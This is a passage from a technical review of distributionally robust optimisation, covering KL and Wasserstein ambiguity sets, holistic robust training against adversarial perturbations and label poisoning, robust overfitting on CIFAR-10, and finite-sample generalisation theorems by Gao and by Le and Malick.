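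Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for clean data. They smooth the KL ball with either a Wasserstein or a Lévy–Prokhorov ball of radius $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the ambiguity set shrinks to the plain KL ball, which any closed, convex set with the same exponential guarantee must contain. Every positive $\epsilon$ gives a valid guarantee, but $\epsilon=0$ can fail completely, so there is no best choice of $\epsilon$. They expect the robust loss to become very sensitive to $\epsilon$ when the class of models is complex, and they explain that the covering number appears because the guarantee ignores the class.

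The order of the two balls matters for other kinds of corruption. Bennouna and Van Parys also consider a weaker poisoner, who corrupts the distribution before the sample is drawn and cannot react to the sample. The natural ambiguity set then has the KL step first and the transport step second. Their guarantee for this set holds for one model at a time and only in the limit of large $n$, because the KL ball around the raw sample again contains no continuous distributions. Adding a small transport step before the KL step, as in Lemma C.2, would extend the finite-sample argument to this case but make the set slightly larger.

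### Trading weights for regions of the data space

A simple bound shows what replaces the number of weights. Use the histogram again, with $k$ cells that are each at most $\delta$ across, and let $h$ be the largest loss of $f$ in each cell. The true loss is at most the average of $h$ under $P$. The adversarial training loss with shifts up to $\delta$ is at least the average of $h$ over the sample, because every training point can reach every other point in its cell. The two averages differ by at most the total variation distance between the histograms. For clean data and a loss between 0 and 1, it follows that with probability at least $1-\beta$,

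$$L(f)\ \le\ \hat L_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)+\frac12\sqrt{\frac kn}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{for all } f.$$

At a resolution of $\delta$, every network amounts to a list of $k$ numbers, which adds about as much to the bound as a model with $k$ weights would. With 100 cells, 10,000 examples and $\beta=0.05$, the true loss is at most 6.2 percentage points above the adversarial training loss, whether the network has a hundred weights or a hundred billion. The HR loss adds protection against poisoning and the best possible exponent, but its guarantee is independent of the number of weights for the same reason.

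The trade helps if the data space is small and the models are large, as when an engineer uses big networks to predict failures from two sensor readings. For a CIFAR-10 network, it replaces the number of weights, 11.2 million, with $10^{2147}$ if images fill the cube.

A larger network can still have a poor certificate. Its size does not affect $r$, but it may affect the HR loss, which is large for a network that behaves like the memorising classifier in the previous section.

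## Robust overfitting and training with the holistic robust loss

A certificate based on the HR loss is useful only if the network's HR loss is low, so *Certified Robust Neural Networks* also gives a method for training networks to minimise it. The method modifies adversarial training, which minimises the average loss on training images that an attacker has altered. One of the method's main aims is to prevent robust overfitting, which occurs when continued adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images.

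### Networks that get worse with training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks against an attacker who can change every pixel by up to a fixed fraction of the brightness range. On CIFAR-10, the robust error, which is the error rate on attacked test images, fell to 43.2% soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The same pattern appeared on other data sets.

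| Data set | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

In ordinary training, the test error usually keeps falling, so engineers often train for as long as they can. Changing the learning rate more gradually made the curves smoother, but the networks still overfitted and their best results were worse.

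The number of weights does not explain robust overfitting either. Networks of every width overfitted, but the lowest robust error reached during training kept falling as the networks got wider. A bound that grows with the parameter count would lead us to expect that error to rise.

The most effective single remedy was early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network with the lowest robust error on them. For a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, this version had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, almost matching the 46.7% of the best version from any point in training. Penalties on large weights left the final robust error at 53% or more. Masking out part of each image or blending pairs of images brought it down to about 49%. Adding 500,000 images with machine-made labels lowered the error to 40.2% at its best point, but the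 error fluctuated so much late in training that this gain also depended on early stopping.

Some apparent progress also came from stopping training at the right time. TRADES, a method that balances ordinary and robust error, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Plain adversarial training with the same architecture and test attack reached 42.3% at its best point in training.

### Robust accuracy since 2020

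The early CIFAR-10 network in the first section had an accuracy of about 96% on attacked training images and 47% on attacked test images. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) report corresponding accuracies of about 80% and 60% for methods from 2020 and 2021. The gap therefore fell from 49 points to 20, but more than half of this reduction came from lower accuracy on the training images.

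Test accuracy has risen further. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses 98 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, which tests them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Their average robust accuracy is 53.4%, and the best model reaches 75.28%. It classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary network. The leaderboard does not record training accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the gap between training and test accuracy remains. Small networks have gained much less. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports about 50% under AutoAttack for two established methods with a PreActResNet-18. Larger networks and more data help, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 this way would take more resources than is practical.

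Standard adversarial training still overfits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the resulting rise in robust error for a ResNet-18, and shows that giving the attacker a different objective from the learner's avoids it. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports another method, in which the final network is almost as robust as the best one found during training.

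### The adversary shift

Theorem 3.2 of *Certified Robust Neural Networks* offers a partial explanation of robust overfitting. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two independent samples of $n$ examples, and let $f_S$ be the model with the lowest adversarial training loss on $S$. Let $S(f)$ be $S$ after an attacker has moved each example to the allowed position where the loss of $f$ is highest, and let $\hat L(f;S)$ be the average loss of $f$ on $S$. The adversarial training loss of $f_S$ is $\hat L(f_S;S(f_S))$.

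The theorem splits up the average gap, $G_{\mathrm{AT}}$, between the true adversarial loss of the trained model and its adversarial training loss. Since $f_S$ does not depend on $S'$, its loss on an attacked $S'$ is, on average, its true adversarial loss. Training on $S'$ also gives the same average training loss as training on $S$, so

$$G_{\mathrm{AT}}=\mathbb E\big[\hat L(f_S;S'(f_S))-\hat L(f_{S'};S'(f_{S'}))\big].$$

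Now add and subtract the loss of $f_S$ on examples attacked with the *other* model in mind:

$$G_{\mathrm{AT}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\hat L(f_S;S'(f_{S'}))-\hat L(f_{S'};S'(f_{S'}))\big]}_{\text{ordinary overfitting gap on attacked data}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\hat L(f_S;S'(f_S))-\hat L(f_S;S'(f_{S'}))\big]}_{\text{adversary shift}}.$$

The adversary shift cannot be negative, because $S'(f_S)$ is the worst version of $S'$ for $f_S$. It is large when a model performs well under attacks on a model trained on different data but badly under attacks on itself. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* interprets this as the model having adapted too closely to the perturbations it met in training.

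For example, an attacker who can change each input coordinate of a linear classifier with weights $w$ by up to $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by moving every coordinate in the direction that hurts the correct label, which depends on the sign of $w_j$. This lowers the correct label's score by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$. An attack designed for different weights $w'$ moves a coordinate in the wrong direction wherever the signs of $w$ and $w'$ disagree, so it lowers the score under $w$ by less. The difference is $2\varepsilon$ times the sum of $|w_j|$ over those coordinates. The adversary shift therefore comes entirely from weights whose sign changes from one sample to the next.

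The first term is an ordinary overfitting gap only under a saddle-point assumption: the attacker cannot raise the loss by changing the attack, and the learner cannot lower it by changing the model while the attacked data stay fixed. The assumption holds for convex losses, such as the logistic regression loss. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the assumption is not guaranteed, although the paper cites work suggesting that it may hold approximately.

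The assumption can fail. Suppose that two networks each have one blind spot near every image, and that the two blind spots are on opposite sides of the image. An attacker can always move the image into the blind spot of the network in use, so both networks have an adversarial loss of 1. But on images that fool the first network, the second has a loss of 0, so the first does not minimise the loss on its own attacked data. If training on $S$ gives one network and training on $S'$ gives the other, the first term is $-1$ and the adversary shift is $1$. The total gap is zero, so there is no overfitting despite the large shift.

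Even when the assumption holds, the theorem compares adversarial training with ordinary training on *attacked* data, so it does not prove that adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training on the original images. It also describes only the finished model, so it cannot explain why the test loss falls and then rises.

### How HR training works

The HR loss is a maximum over infinitely many distributions, but Bennouna and Van Parys reduced it to a choice of $n+1$ numbers. For $n$ training examples,

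$$L_{\mathrm{HR}}(f)=\max_q\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\tilde\ell(f,z_i)+q_0\max_{z\in\mathcal Z}\ell(f,z)\Big\},$$

where $\tilde\ell$ is the adversarial loss for shifts in $\mathcal N$, and $q_i$ is the share of the total that example $i$ receives. Each example starts with a share of $1/n$. The adversary can transfer a total of up to $\alpha$ from the examples to the worst point in the data space, then adjust all the shares within a KL divergence of $r$. Finding the best shares is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

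Training repeats three steps for each minibatch, a small group of training examples:

1. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a damaging perturbation of each image. In the CIFAR-10 experiments on robust overfitting, it changes each pixel by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss, brings the result back within the limit of 8/255, and repeats this ten times.
2. A solver finds the shares that maximise the total loss on the perturbed images, within the limits set by $\alpha$ and $r$.
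3. The optimiser takes a gradient step to reduce this total, keeping the perturbed images and shares fixed. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of a maximum is the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs, so there is no need to differentiate through the first two steps.

With $\alpha=0$ and $r>0$, images with a high loss gain influence. The share of image $i$ is proportional to $1/(\eta-\ell_i)$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss and $\eta$ is a threshold above the highest loss in the minibatch. For example, if a tenth of the images have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, setting $r=0.1$ raises the combined share of the high-loss images from 10% to 28%.

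The solver's computation depends on the size of the minibatch, not on the network or the images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data took 2.75 minutes with HR training and 2.60 with plain adversarial training, an increase of just under 6%. The PGD search takes most of this time, since ordinary training took only 0.24 minutes. With a small network on MNIST, where everything else is fast, the solver increased the time from 0.28 to 1.30 minutes.

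### What the experiments found

The first experiments in *Certified Robust Neural Networks* test one parameter at a time, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without attacks on the test images. To study sampling error, the researchers trained on random subsets of 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the data, with $r$ between 0 and 0.25 and ten trials for each setting. A positive $r$ lowered the average test loss, especially on the smallest subsets, and made it vary less between trials. To study poisoning, they gave up to 25% of the training images a random wrong label. A positive $\alpha$ lowered the test loss, most of all when many labels were wrong, but too large a value raised it.

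Next came a replication of the robust-overfitting experiment, with a PreActResNet-18, 200 passes through the data and $\alpha=0$.

| Method | Final robust error | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 53.9% | 46.8% |
| TRADES | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| HR training | 49.6% | 47.8% |
| Plain adversarial training with early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |

HR training removed most of the late deterioration, but early stopping still gave a better network. The paper argues that early stopping may be unreliable in practice because the error changes so steeply around the best point. That is possible, but in the experiment by Rice and colleagues, 1,000 held-out images were enough to find nearly the best network. (The early-stopping figures in the two papers are identical, so they were probably not the result of a new run.)

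HR training improved the test loss more than the test error. Under plain adversarial training, the test cross-entropy loss rose sharply because the network became increasingly confident in its mistakes. With modest values of $r$, the loss fell throughout training. This makes sense because the solver gives the most weight to confident mistakes.

In the last set of experiments, the researchers kept a random quarter of the training data, gave 10% of those images wrong labels, attacked the test images, or did several of these at once. The table shows average test errors over ten trials.

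| Method | Clean data | Attack | Quarter of data, wrong labels | Quarter of data, attack | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR training | 9.0% | 18.5% | 25.3% | 33.0% | 36.6% |
| Plain adversarial training | 10.6% | 20.2% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 40.6% |
| Total variation loss | 9.8% | 40.8% | 25.3% | 43.9% | 50.6% |
| Adversarial training of an ensemble | 18.6% | 27.8% | 37.0% | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| Ordinary training | 9.4% | 35.4% | 28.8% | 43.9% | 52.2% |

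HR training was the best or joint best in every column, with a substantial lead of four points under all three problems. However, its settings were chosen on validation data from 64 combinations, compared with four for plain adversarial training. One of those four was no attack, which is ordinary training, yet the models selected for plain adversarial training did 1.2 points worse than ordinary training on clean data. Differences of about a point may therefore come from the selection. The attack was also weak. Its Euclidean length was at most 0.1, a fifth of the limit that Rice and colleagues used, because the stronger attack made training break down on such small, corrupted data sets.

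### Does the training loss bound the test loss?

In the experiments with combined corruption, the final HR training loss was usually higher than the loss on attacked test images. The training losses of the other methods did not provide such a bound. In the poisoning experiments, the HR loss was also an upper bound when $\alpha$ was about equal to the fraction of wrong labels or larger.

The uniform guarantee from the previous section does not explain this success. With a quarter of CIFAR-10 and $r\le0.2$, $rn$ is at most 2,500. For a margin of $\delta=0.1$, the theorem would require the data to fit into fewer than 700 balls. In the 200-pass replication, the theorem does not apply, because it requires a positive $\alpha$ and a training attack slightly stronger than the test attack.

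The algorithm also only approximates the HR loss in the theorem. PGD may miss the worst perturbation of an image. The algorithm replaces the worst loss over the whole data space with the worst loss in the minibatch. It also applies the limits $\alpha$ and $r$ to each minibatch separately, so the adversary cannot concentrate its changes on the minibatches where they would do most damage. For a fixed network, each of these approximations can lower the result but not raise it.

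The second replacement can make a large difference. If every image in a minibatch has a loss of 1, changing the shares cannot raise the total above 1. But if the worst loss in the data space is 13.8, as in the previous section's cross-entropy example, the true HR loss with $r=0.1$ is at least 2.2.

When $\alpha=0$, the extra term for the worst point has no effect on the algorithm, because increasing the share of the worst image in the minibatch raises the loss at least as much.

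The reported test loss has a similar weakness, because it also comes from a PGD attack, and a better attack could push it above the training loss. The experiments show that the HR training loss can be a useful estimate of the test loss, but they do not prove that it is an upper bound.

### A second group's results

In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared HR training with plain adversarial training and their own method, repeating each experiment three times. The table gives robust accuracy on test images when each pixel can change by up to 8/255.

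| Data set and network | Attack | Plain adversarial training | HR training | Wasserstein–KL training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD, 10 steps | 45.2% | 47.3% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 41.6% | 42.0% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, 10 steps | 48.8% | 48.5% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD, 10 steps | 21.9% | 21.2% | 23.1% |

HR training's advantage of about two points on CIFAR-10 shrank to 0.4 points under AutoAttack, about the size of the variation between runs. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from PGD being less effective against the HR-trained network. HR training did not improve final accuracy with the larger network or on CIFAR-100. Early stopping again did well. The plain ResNet-18 reached 52.9% on CIFAR-10 during training, above the final accuracy of either alternative.

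The method of Liu and colleagues keeps the KL ball in the HR loss but replaces the first ball with a Wasserstein ball, which limits how far the images move on average. Adding the KL step, which allows for sampling error, raised the ResNet-18's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD by two points, from 46.6%. A larger KL radius reduced overfitting further but lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 84.8% with no KL step to 80.4% with a radius of 0.2.

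This method comes with a uniform guarantee that again depends on the covering number of the data space, not the number of weights. Liu and colleagues argue that the covering number is manageable in practice because the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 is only about 26, but it seems too large at their own settings. With a KL radius of 0.1, 50,000 images and pixel changes of up to 8/255, the theorem gives a useful probability only if about 900 balls of radius 0.016 can cover the data. A square with sides of length 1 needs 1,024 such balls, and a 26-dimensional cube needs about $10^{39}$.

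## Wasserstein balls that shrink like one over the square root of n

For a generalisation bound, the robust training loss only has to be at least as high as the true loss for every model in the class. A Wasserstein ball around the training data can achieve this without containing the true distribution $P$. Containing $P$ would require a much larger ball, with a radius that shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions.

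For the linear losses $\ell(f_w,z)=\langle w,z\rangle$, let $v$ be the true mean of the data minus the sample mean. Shifting every training point by $v$ gives a sample with the true mean, so every linear loss has the same average on it as under $P$. The shifted sample is within a $W_1$ distance of $|v|$ from the original, so the worst-case average loss over a ball of radius $|v|$ is at least the average under $P$, for all linear losses at once. For 50,000 points drawn evenly from the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, $|v|$ is about $1/\sqrt n=0.0045$, while the $W_1$ distance from the sample to $P$ is over 1.3.

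With a radius of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, the robust loss bounds the true loss only if the function class is limited. Suppose the class contains every function with Lipschitz constant at most 1. One of these functions has a generalisation gap equal to $W_1(P_n,P)$, and a $W_1$ ball of radius $r$ raises its loss by at most $r$. To cover the gap, $r$ must therefore be at least $W_1(P_n,P)$, which means the ball must contain $P$.

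### The dual form

Let $c(z,z')$ be the cost of moving a unit of mass from $z$ to $z'$, and let $W_c(P_n,Q)$ be the lowest average cost of reshaping $P_n$ into $Q$. The robust training loss $\hat R_r(f)$ is the highest expected loss over all $Q$ with $W_c(P_n,Q)\le r$, so $r$ is the adversary's transport budget. The true robust loss $R_r(f)$ has the same definition with $P$ in place of $P_n$. The dual form replaces the search over distributions by a search over one number:

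$$\hat R_r(f)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(f,z_i)\Big\},\qquad \phi_\lambda(f,z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(f,z')-\lambda c(z,z')\big\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. One direction of the formula is easy to prove. For any plan within the budget, the average loss after the move equals the average of $\ell(f,z')-\lambda c(z,z')$ plus $\lambda$ times the average cost. The first part is at most the average of $\phi_\lambda$, and the second is at most $\lambda r$. A theorem of Blanchet and Murthy shows that the best $\lambda$ gives equality.

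For example, let the transport cost be the distance moved, and let the loss be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gets all 100 training points right, and the distances from these points to the nearest mistake are 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 1. With a budget of $r=0.0105$, the adversary can move the 14 nearest points, whose distances add up to $100r=1.05$, so the robust training error is 14%. The dual form gives the same answer at $\lambda=7$, where moving a point to a mistake raises the loss by more than $\lambda$ times the distance only if the distance is below $1/7$. This is true of exactly those 14 points. The optimal $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows, and it reaches zero at $r=0.505$, when the adversary can move every point to a mistake.

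### One more number in the uniform bound

The dual form also holds for $P$, with an expectation in place of the average. Comparing the two robust losses therefore means comparing averages of $\phi_\lambda$ on the sample with its expectations under $P$, and the tools from the first section apply. Let $\lambda_{\rm low}$ be a lower limit on the price, and define

$$\alpha_n=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F,\ \lambda\ge\lambda_{\rm low}}\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathbb E_P[\phi_\lambda(f,z)]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(f,z_i)\Big).$$

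This is a worst gap over the class and one extra number. For every $f$ and every $\lambda\ge\lambda_{\rm low}$,

$$\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(f,z_i)\ \ge\ \lambda(r-\alpha_n)+\mathbb E_P[\phi_\lambda(f,z)].$$

If the best price is never below $\lambda_{\rm low}$, minimising both sides over $\lambda$ gives

$$\hat R_r(f)\ \ge\ R_{r-\alpha_n}(f)\ \ge\ L(f)\qquad\text{whenever } r\ge\alpha_n .$$

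The number of data coordinates does not appear in this argument, because the budget has to exceed a uniform gap, typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, rather than the distance from $P_n$ to $P$. Any budget left over protects against a change in the data source, because $R_{r-\alpha_n}(f)$ is at least the expected loss under every distribution within $r-\alpha_n$ of $P$.

The lower limit matters because of the division by $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the term $\lambda r$ is too small to make up for the sampling error in $\phi_\lambda$.

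### From smooth losses to continuous ones

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoided the problem of small $\lambda$ by fixing $\lambda$ in advance. The true robust loss is then at most $\lambda r$ plus the training average of $\phi_\lambda$, plus a uniform gap of order $1/\sqrt n$. This holds for any radius $r$, which need not shrink as the sample grows, but the term $\lambda r$ remains in the bound. If the loss is smooth and the transport cost is the squared distance, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the maximisation in $\phi_\lambda$ concave, so gradient ascent finds the true maximum. This does not apply to ReLU networks, because they are not smooth.

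Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let the ball shrink. Earlier work by Blanchet and colleagues had reached the $1/\sqrt n$ rate only in the limit of large $n$. Gao's bound holds for finite samples, with a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ and an extra term of order $1/n$, up to logarithms. It assumes that any distribution close to $P$ in KL divergence is also close in Wasserstein distance:

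$$W_q(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)}\qquad\text{for all } Q.$$

For $W_1$, this condition holds if and only if the tails of $P$ are about as light as those of a Gaussian, and it always holds for bounded data. For $W_2$, the condition is stronger. The condition implies that, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, a single fixed loss with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ has a gap of at most $\Lambda\sqrt{\tau t/n}$. A $W_1$ ball of radius $r$ adds exactly $r\Lambda$ to the training loss if the loss rises at its steepest rate arbitrarily far away, and then $r=\sqrt{\tau t/n}$ is enough to cover the gap for one model. A ReLU network is often steepest in some small region, so it generally does not meet this requirement on the loss. For $W_2$, Gao also requires the gradient of the loss to be Lipschitz, which excludes ReLU networks altogether.

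In *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* (2021), An and Gao extended the approach to piecewise smooth losses, but their bounds contain abstract approximation constants. In *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023), Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick removed the extra terms, so the robust training loss is itself an upper bound on the true loss. However, they needed differentiable losses, the squared Euclidean cost and a strong condition on where each loss has its maximum. In *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, Le and Malick dropped all three requirements.

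| Result | Loss, as a function of the data | Transport cost | Data | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | smooth, bounded | strongly convex, such as squared distance | no compactness needed | order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Gao, $W_1$ | Lipschitz, steepest far away | distance | light tails | order $1/n$ |
| Gao, $W_2$ | Lipschitz gradient | squared distance | stronger condition than light tails | order $1/n$ |
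| Azizian and colleagues | differentiable | squared Euclidean distance | compact and convex | none |
| Le and Malick | continuous | any continuous cost that is zero only for no move | compact | none |

### The theorem of Le and Malick

Suppose that the data space is compact and the cost is as in the last row of the table. The losses must be continuous and form a compact set when we measure the distance between two losses by their largest difference anywhere in the data space. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value of any loss, and let $N(t)$ be the largest number of losses in the class that are all at least $t$ apart. Dudley's entropy,

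$$\mathcal I=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\log N(t)}\,dt,$$

must be finite. The critical radius is

$$r_{\rm crit}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\min\{c(z,z'):\ z'\text{ maximises }\ell(f,\cdot)\}\big].$$

For each model, this is the average transport cost from a data point to the nearest point where that model's loss is highest. The infimum is the smallest such average over all models.

If $r_{\rm crit}>0$, Le and Malick prove that there is a $\lambda_{\rm low}>0$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

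$$\hat R_r(f)\ge L(f)\ \text{ for all } f\in\mathcal F,\qquad\text{provided } r>\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\ \text{ and }\ n>\frac{16(\alpha+\beta)^2}{r_{\rm crit}^2}.$$

The constants are

$$\alpha=48\Big(M+\frac1{\lambda_{\rm low}}\Big)\Big(\mathcal I+\frac2{\lambda_{\rm low}}\Big)+\frac{2M}{\lambda_{\rm low}}\sqrt{2\log\frac2\delta},\qquad
\beta=\frac{96\,\mathcal I}{\lambda_{\rm low}}+\frac{4M}{\lambda_{\rm low}}\sqrt{2\log\frac4\delta}.$$

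The budget $r$ limits the transport cost, not the distance. With the squared distance as the cost, a budget of $\alpha/\sqrt n$ is a $W_2$ ball of radius $\sqrt\alpha\,n^{-1/4}$. This affects how loose the bound can be. If the cost is the $q$-th power of the distance and every loss has Lipschitz constant at most $\Lambda$, then for small enough $r$, again with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\hat R_r(f)\le L(f)+\Lambda\Big(r+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\Big)^{1/q}\quad\text{for all } f.$$

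For $q=2$ the looseness therefore shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$. Gao's $W_2$ result, with its stronger assumptions, has a true $1/\sqrt n$ radius.

### Why the price stays above a limit

The proof needs a single $\lambda_{\rm low}$ that bounds the dual multiplier $\lambda$ from below for every model. When $\lambda = 0$, the adversary moves every point to a maximum of the loss, and the average transport cost is at least $r_{\rm crit}$ for every model. Le and Malick show that the smallest average transport cost over the class tends to $r_{\rm crit}$ as $\lambda$ falls to zero. We can therefore choose $\lambda_{\rm low}$ so that the average is at least $r_{\rm crit}/4$ for every model whenever $\lambda$ is below $2\lambda_{\rm low}$. If the radius of the Wasserstein ball is smaller than $r_{\rm crit}/4$, $\lambda$ must then be above $2\lambda_{\rm low}$.

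This argument concerns $P$, but the bound needs the same result for the sample. The dual objective is convex in $\lambda$, so its minimum cannot lie below $\lambda_{\rm low}$ if the objective is no higher at $2\lambda_{\rm low}$ than at $\lambda_{\rm low}$. It is therefore enough to check the sampling error at these two values of $\lambda$, and $\beta$ comes from this check.

The theorem does not require the loss to be differentiable with respect to the data. The total amount by which the adversary moves the data can jump as the penalty on movement changes, because the best destination for a point can switch suddenly. The proof uses tools for non-smooth functions to rule out a jump in the wrong direction at zero, and continuity and compactness are enough for this step. The theorem therefore covers ReLU activations and max-pooling, provided the weights lie in a bounded, closed set. It does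 not cover a loss that counts mistakes, because such a loss is discontinuous.

The drawback of this generality is that the proof shows only that $\lambda_{\rm low}$ exists, so nobody can calculate the radius for a deep network from the theorem. For logistic regression with the squared distance as the transport cost, Le and Malick give an explicit lower bound on $\lambda_{\rm low}$, but it is exponentially small. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the weight vectors have lengths between 1 and 2, the bound is about $1/24{,}000$. The resulting $\alpha$ is more than $5\times10^{10}$, so bringing the budget down to 1 would take about $3\times10^{21}$ examples.

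Entropic regularisation also gives an explicit $\lambda_{\rm low}$. It penalises the adversary, with weight $\epsilon$, for departing from a random reference plan, which makes $\phi_\lambda$ smooth. But $\lambda_{\rm low}$ then scales like $e^{-M/\epsilon}$, which is about $2\times10^{-9}$ for $M=1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$. The regularised loss also bounds only an approximation to the true loss.

### A perfect model breaks the theorem

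If some model in the class has zero loss everywhere in the data space, every point already maximises its loss, so $r_{\rm crit}=0$ and no sample is large enough for the theorem to apply. More generally, if $P$ covers the whole data space, Le and Malick show that $r_{\rm crit}$ is positive if and only if no model in the class has a constant loss. They consider this condition reasonable because no real model fits the true distribution perfectly.

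However, a constant loss can be nonzero. A ten-class network whose last layer is all zeros gives every label a probability of 0.1, so its cross-entropy loss is $\log 10$ on every example. Any class that includes this network has a critical radius of zero, and an ordinary limit on the size of the weights does not exclude the network. For linear models, Le and Malick require the weights to stay a fixed distance from zero, and a deep-learning version would need a similar restriction.

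The damage is limited, though, and a small change to the argument repairs it. Let $C$ be the highest transport cost between any two points, and choose any price $\lambda_0>0$. If the best price for a model is below $\lambda_0$, its robust training loss is within $\lambda_0C$ of its highest possible loss, because the adversary could move every point to the maximum for less than that. If the best price is $\lambda_0$ or more, the earlier argument applies with $\lambda_0$ in place of $\lambda_{\rm low}$. Either way,

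$$L(f)\le\hat R_r(f)+\lambda_0C\quad\text{for all } f$$

once $r$ exceeds the corresponding $\alpha_n$. This version needs no critical radius, but it has an extra term, and a lower $\lambda_0$ requires a larger budget.

The critical radius also limits the budget from above. If $r\ge r_{\rm crit}$, some model in the class has a true robust loss equal to its highest possible loss, and that value is useless as a bound. A useful budget must therefore lie between $\alpha/\sqrt n$ and roughly $r_{\rm crit}$.

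### "Dimension-free" refers to the data

The $1/\sqrt n$ rate removes the dimension of the data from the exponent, but the radius still depends on the number of weights through the entropy. For a model with $p$ weights in a bounded set, and a loss that is Lipschitz in both the weights and the data, Le and Malick say that $\mathcal I$ is proportional to $\sqrt p$. The radius $\alpha/\sqrt n$ is therefore of order $\sqrt{p/n}$, as in parameter-counting bounds for ordinary losses.

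Gao's covering argument makes the same dependence easy to see. It places a grid on the set of weights and applies the single-model bound at every grid point, with the radius

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\tau\big(t+p\log(1+2Bn)\big)}{n}},$$

where $B$ is the diameter of the set of weights. (Gao writes $d$ for both the data dimension and the number of weights, which are equal in the linear examples.) Take data of diameter 1, for which $\tau=\tfrac12$ is enough, with $B=1$, $n=50{,}000$ and 95% confidence. A model with ten weights needs a radius of 0.034. With the 11.2 million weights of ResNet-18, the radius is 36, although no two data points are more than 1 apart.

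Ignoring constants, the new radius $\sqrt{p/n}$ is smaller than the old radius $n^{-1/d}$ only if $p<n^{1-2/d}$. For CIFAR-10 this means fewer than about 49,600 weights, just under the number of training images. The faster rate therefore helps small models on high-dimensional data, but not networks with more weights than training examples.

### How many examples the theorem needs

The constants make Le and Malick's requirements much stricter than the rate suggests. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, with $M=1$. Moving a point then raises the loss by at most 1, so under a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost, the adversary never moves a point at a transport cost above $1/\lambda$. When the penalty is $2\lambda_{\rm low}$, the average transport cost is at least $r_{\rm crit}/4$, so $\lambda_{\rm low}\le2/r_{\rm crit}$. Putting this into the formulas for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with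 $\delta=0.05$ shows that $n$ must be over 51,000 for any class, even one with almost no entropy, which is more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

The class in the first section's example has $p$ weights, each between 0 and 1. If the largest difference between two losses equals the largest difference between their weights, the entropy is about $1.07\sqrt p$, so the radius is at least $51\sqrt{p/n}$. If no move costs more than 1, the radius is useful only when there are more than 2,600 examples per weight. The condition on $n$ is stricter and requires at least 260,000 examples per weight, or nearly three trillion images for a class with as many weights as ResNet-18.

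Better proofs could reduce the factor of 48, which comes from a general-purpose concentration inequality. They could also use the fact that training reaches only a small part of the class, as Le and Malick suggest. Neither change would remove the $\sqrt p$ unless the reachable part had much lower entropy.

### Linear models can lose the parameter count

For linear predictors, Gao obtains a radius that depends on neither $p$ nor $d$, for the same reason as in the mean-shifting example. The sampling error of $\langle w,x\rangle$ is at most $|w|$ times the error in the mean, and a $W_1$ ball of radius $r$ adds $r|w|$ to the loss. Both are proportional to $|w|$, so one radius works for every weight vector.

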